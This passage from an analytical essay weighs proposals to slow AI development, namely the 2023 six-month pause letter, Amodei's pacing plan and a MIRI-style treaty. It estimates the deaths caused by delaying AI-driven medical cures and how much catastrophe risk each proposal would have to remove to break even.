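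A cut of 7 points is also harder to achieve than it sounds. Suppose there were a 40 percent chance of an accident bad enough to shake the public, a 40 percent chance that governments would then respond with broad restrictions, and a 25 percent chance that these would last 15 years. The chance of a long freeze would be the product of the three, or 4 percent, so even a slowdown that prevented every accident could cut it by only 4 points. If the restrictions had a 60 percent chance of lasting, the chance of a freeze would be nearly 10 percent. To cut that by 7 points, the slowdown would have to prevent, not just postpone, about 70 percent of the accidents.

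Avoiding a backlash can offset some of the deaths caused by a slowdown, even if it doesn't offset all of them. Cutting the chance of a 15-year freeze by 2 percentage points prevents about 1.1 million deaths on average. On the middle estimate, that leaves 2.6 million deaths to offset, so the slowdown would need to reduce extinction-level risk by about 0.03 percentage points instead of 0.045.

### Pauses that last too long or go wrong

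A slowdown can also cause the freeze it was supposed to prevent. In March 2011, after the nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, the German government ordered the country's oldest reactors to close for three months. They never reopened, and within months parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022. Germany had planned to abandon nuclear power since 2002 and had only recently extended the deadline, so the temporary closure mostly sped up an existing policy. In a 2019 working paper, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated that the closures led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

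In December 2015 the US Congress barred the FDA from considering any treatment that would edit the genes of a human embryo meant for pregnancy. The ban was a clause in an annual budget and would have expired after a year, but Congress has kept renewing it. Other pauses have ended. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted that pause more than three years later, in December 2017.

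Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium on AI could turn into a "de facto permaban". One reason is that people put off unpleasant things. When the launch date arrives, they may think "not today", and they may think the same on the next date. He compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water.

A requirement for proof of safety could have the same effect. If a law lets development resume only when companies prove that an AI has no hidden aims, and nobody knows how to prove that, the pause will not end. This is a problem for the advice to end a slowdown when systems pass certain tests instead of on a fixed date. A fixed date guarantees an end, but the systems may still be dangerous when it arrives. A law could combine the two by naming tests that researchers already know how to run and expiring unless legislators vote to renew it. The embryo ban shows that they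 might renew it every year without much thought.

The risk of a permanent pause belongs in the same calculation as the risk of backlash. Suppose a one-year pause cuts the chance of a 15-year freeze after an accident by 10 percentage points, well above the break-even of 7. That prevents an expected 1.5 years of delay. But if the pause also has a 4 percent chance of lasting 15 years, its expected length is 1.56 years, so it causes slightly more delay than it prevents. Each point of risk that the pause will last 15 years cancels roughly one point of avoided backlash.

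The number of lives lost to a permanent ban on new AI would be finite, as long as ordinary research could find the same cures. If a cure is 30 years away without new AI and 15 years away with it, the ban delays it by 15 years.

Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could do harm, and several would affect patients directly. Poor regulation could slow useful applications without reducing the real dangers. An exemption for national security could move AI development from civilian companies to the military, which has less reason to look for cancer drugs. If a pause came too early, people might later think it had been pointless and be unwilling to pause when it mattered.

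He also worries that if companies keep improving chips and algorithms while they are banned from training new models, AI could leap ahead suddenly when the ban is lifted. Patients would then lose less time than the pause lasted, because AI would catch up quickly. But society would have had no chance to get used to the intermediate models, and an accident might be more likely, so the pause could worsen the backlash it was meant to prevent.

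Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these dangers is, and he accepts that a failed campaign for a pause could do some good, such as by persuading governments to fund safety research as a milder alternative. His list is still useful because the dangers depend heavily on who imposes the pause. A company that stops while it is ahead creates no new agency, and its pause ends when a rival catches up. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September was close to this, though OpenAI did not have much of a lead. A government moratorium can last longer, and he thinks it is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a popular movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. A strictly enforced worldwide ban is the hardest to escape, because development could not continue in any country.

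By that standard, the mood in Washington at the end of 2026 is concerning. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the bill would create a Cabinet-level department to police AI. Sanders is promoting it as part of such a movement. A serious accident would strengthen that movement, and legislators would probably write a worse law in a panic than with time to think. Someone who fears a permanent ban therefore has a reason to support a modest slowdown now, provided that it makes accidents less likely and has a credible end. One of Bostrom's examples is an agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

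## Applying the method to three proposals to slow AI

Some proposals would slow AI for months and others for decades, and they would not all bind the same companies. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. Amodei hopes his 2026 plan would gain "an extra year or two". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, want a treaty with no end date.

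All three proposals can be compared using the low, middle and high values for the preventable share and the pass-through. The results are illustrations, not forecasts, and the people who made the proposals did not produce them.

### Six months without models stronger than GPT-4

The institute published its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In it, the institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter has 31,810 signatures, but no major company paused.

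The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue and that people could keep using systems already on the market. Doctors and scientists would still have had GPT-4, and developers could have kept improving AlphaFold and other specialised tools. The institute suggested that the pause could apply to training runs above a certain amount of computing. It conceded that the oversight it wanted would take longer than six months to set up, so supporters of the pause might well have asked to extend it.

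The low value for the delay is three months, because companies could have improved their algorithms and data during the pause and then made up some of the lost time. The middle value is the six months in the letter, and the high value is a year, in case the pause had been extended.

These values apply to the letter as proposed in 2023. The same threshold would stop far more AI development in December 2026, because companies built models more powerful than GPT-4 long ago.

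### Amodei's pacing plan

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The steps have no fixed length, though he hopes they will gain a year or two.

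On 30 November, Amodei (2026) added more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes five principles for a law, two of which would slow development directly. One would require a company that has trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The other would let regulators block companies from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but proposes no specific thresholds.

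The waiting period would slow medicine only by delaying later models, because biologists could still use the new model during the wait. Four full waits of 90 days add up to about a year, and eight to about two years, but the real delay would be shorter because companies could carry on with their older models during the waits. Regulators would probably have to extend the waits or block some training altogether to gain the time Amodei wants.

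Anthropic has begun with smaller steps. It is trying out a 14-day version of the wait, Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The company may also extend its six-week delay to the first stage of training its next model if its security is still not good enough in January. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

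Lotz also reports that Anthropic has paused model launches. This pause could delay medical research more directly than the training delay does, because outside scientists cannot use a finished model until the company releases it.

Some critics doubt that the plan would make AI much safer. Safety experts quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) argue that the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that evaluators have not received the full access that companies promised them. If these critics are right, delaying cures could still cause as many deaths, but the plan would save fewer people from catastrophe.

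The low, middle and high lengths for this plan are 1, 1.5 and 2 years.

### A treaty with no end date

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom summarises their proposal as a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. He adds that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help. Those people would first have to be born and grow up, so 20 years is a reasonable delay to assume, and perhaps a short one.

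The two writers offer sample wording in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, but they call it an illustration and say they are not policymakers. MIRI's governance researchers have worked out a fuller version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until AI development could proceed without risking catastrophe. People could keep using current AI that is safe. This version has a condition for ending the restrictions, but nobody knows when it could be met.

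A ban on algorithm research would affect medicine more broadly than the other two proposals would, because biologists borrow many of their methods from general AI. The training limits might also stop the largest protein models, depending on where governments set the threshold.

No such treaty existed by December 2026. The nearest thing in the United States is Sanders and Casar's bill, which Sanders plans to revive when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, a much lower bar than the word usually implies. The definition would probably cover Amodei's "virtual biologist", so the bill would permanently forbid the kind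 of AI that the most hopeful medical forecasts depend on. OpenAI's leaders have suggested raising the permitted level of intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve, which is closer to pacing than to a ban.

### Deaths and break-even risks

For the middle values of the pacing plan, the formula for deaths from delay gives

1.5 years × 62.4 million deaths a year × 0.10 × 0.6 = 5.6 million.

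That is 0.07 percent of the people alive, so if only existing people count, the plan would have to cut catastrophe risk by 0.07 percentage points.

| Proposal | Values | Length | Preventable share | Pass-through | Deaths from delay | Fall in risk that repays them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Low | 3 months | 1% | 0.2 | 31,000 | 0.0004 points |
| | Middle | 6 months | 10% | 0.6 | 1.9 million | 0.02 points |
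| | High | 1 year | 50% | 1 | 31 million | 0.38 points |
| Pacing plan | Low | 1 year | 1% | 0.2 | 125,000 | 0.0015 points |
| | Middle | 1.5 years | 10% | 0.6 | 5.6 million | 0.07 points |
| | High | 2 years | 50% | 1 | 62 million | 0.76 points |
| Treaty | Low | 20 years | 1% | 0.2 | 2.5 million | 0.03 points |
| | Middle | 20 years | 10% | 0.6 | 75 million | 0.91 points |
| | High | 20 years | 50% | 1 | 620 million | 7.6 points |

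Readers can also use their own values. If every death were preventable and the pass-through were 1, each year of slowdown would have to cut the risk by roughly 0.76 percentage points. If a tenth of deaths were preventable and the pass-through were 0.3, about 0.02 percentage points would be enough.

On the middle values, the pause proposed in the 2023 letter needed to reduce the risk so little to break even that the verdict depends mainly on whether it would have lowered the risk at all. If the risk was 10 percent, six months of work had to remove only about 1/430 of it. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. But the institute mainly wanted companies to use the time to coordinate and governments to start overseeing the companies, and neither required a more capable model to study.

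The death estimates in the letter's rows may also be too high, because the pause would have exempted specialised tools. In the earlier example, such an exemption prevented more than 60 percent of the deaths from delay. The same reduction would lower the letter's middle total from 1.9 million to about 700,000.

The preventable share affects the verdict on the pacing plan more than the length or the pass-through does. Raising it from 10 to 50 percent, with the other middle values unchanged, raises the break-even from 0.07 to 0.34 percentage points. Amodei's medical forecast is close to the high values, on which a two-year delay has to cut the risk by 0.76 points to break even. If he thought the risk was 10 percent, the extra time would have to remove about a thirteenth of it. He expects the extra time to "greatly reduce" the risk, so his optimism about cures is compatible with his request for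 a slowdown. Someone who shares that optimism but puts the risk at 0.5 percent should reject a two-year delay, because even removing the whole risk would not make up for the deaths caused by delaying cures.

### Why the simple sum fails over 20 years

The treaty's rows multiply one year's deaths by 20, as though medicine would make no progress without new AI. Suppose instead that ordinary research would find the cures at a steady rate over the next 30 years. During a 20-year ban, researchers would find two-thirds of them anyway, after ten years on average. The ban would delay the rest by the full 20 years, so the average delay is

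(2/3 × 10) + (1/3 × 20) = 13.3 years.

With the middle values, the treaty would then lead to about 50 million deaths instead of 75 million, and the break-even would fall from 0.91 to 0.61 points. If the ban never ended, the average delay would be only 15 years, with about 56 million deaths and a break-even of 0.68 points. Whether the ban lasts 20 years or forever makes little difference for cures that people could find without new AI in a few decades.

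The delay matters much more if the cures are far off. If AI would otherwise compress a century of research, and the cures are spread evenly over that century, a 20-year ban delays them by 18 years on average and a permanent ban by 50. Using the high values, the break-even is 6.8 points for the 20-year ban and 19 points for the permanent one. All these totals are somewhat low because deaths will rise as the world's population ages.

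The sum also fails if AI would cure ageing. It then gives a break-even of about 14 points for a 20-year ban, whatever the risk is today. But United Nations projections imply that roughly 18 percent of the people now alive will die in the next 20 years, so at most 82 percent could benefit from a launch after the ban, however safe it was.

The rule for when waiting is worthwhile can account for this. If the risk today is 20 percent, launching now gives 80 percent of people the longer life. To match that after 20 years, the chance of success has to be 0.80 ÷ 0.82, or about 98 percent. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting risks, assuming that a successful launch stops ageing immediately.

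| Risk of catastrophe if launched today | Risk after 20 years at which the ban breaks even | Fall needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None is low enough | No fall is enough |
| 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| 50% | 39% | 11 points |
| 95% | 94% | 1 point |

Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain, so for them even a small improvement in safety would justify the wait. Barnett, who thinks the risk is very low, should oppose the treaty even if it made AI perfectly safe.

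For people between those extremes, the verdict depends most on whether they expect AI to cure ageing. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and expects only the middle medical gains should accept a 20-year ban if it removes about a sixteenth of the risk. If the same person becomes convinced that AI would end ageing, and counts only existing people, no reduction in risk is large enough to justify the ban.

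### Rivals who do not slow down

So far, every developer has slowed down together. If some carry on, the slowdown delays fewer cures but also removes less risk.

Suppose American companies stop improving their models for 18 months, while Chinese companies, which are nine months behind, keep going at the same speed. After nine months the Chinese models catch up, and the best models in the world start improving again. If scientists everywhere can use those models, the slowdown delays medicine by nine months instead of 18. With the middle values, the delay causes 2.8 million deaths instead of 5.6 million, and the break-even falls to 0.03 points.

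Even that smaller cut in risk may be hard to achieve. The world has gained nine months at most, and a different country is now in the lead. If that country's companies take fewer precautions, the slowdown could increase the risk, leaving no benefit to offset the deaths from delay.

The nine-month gap is close to Amodei's estimate. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on his essay. The leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A six-week delay to all advanced AI would lead to about 430,000 deaths using the middle values, but Anthropic's delay applies to only one company. If a competitor's models are equally useful to biologists, the number of deaths from Anthropic's delay could be close to zero. The gain in safety is also limited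 to Anthropic's own models, unless other companies follow its example.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game who would all be better off cooperating, but who each fear being the only one to do so. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute responded to this worry by arguing that a six-month pause was too short for others to catch up. But if others couldn't catch up, they also couldn't supply the models that the paused companies would have built, and the pause would have delayed cures by the full six months.

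According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to stop China from overtaking the United States by restricting its access to advanced chips and preventing companies from stealing American models or training their own on those models' answers. These measures would make pacing safer for the United States, but they would also delay any cures that Chinese AI might have found. In *America First*, mtslive suggests that slowing American companies would probably slow open models in other countries too, but admits this is speculation. If so, the loss of life and the time gained for safety would both be closer to those from a worldwide slowdown.

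Governments have shown little interest in slowing down together. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused, and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei himself thinks a global pause is unlikely. thezvi considers China a weaker objection, because he thinks the United States has a large lead and other ways to restrain China.

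The treaty would largely avoid this problem if the United States, China and other countries with advanced AI joined and obeyed it. The bill from Sanders and Casar would not, at least at first. It would bind American companies and direct the government to seek agreements abroad. If no other country followed and Chinese companies stayed nine months behind, a permanent American ban would delay the world's best AI by only about nine months. The ban would cause far fewer deaths from delayed cures than a worldwide ban, but after those nine months it would do little to prevent a catastrophe.
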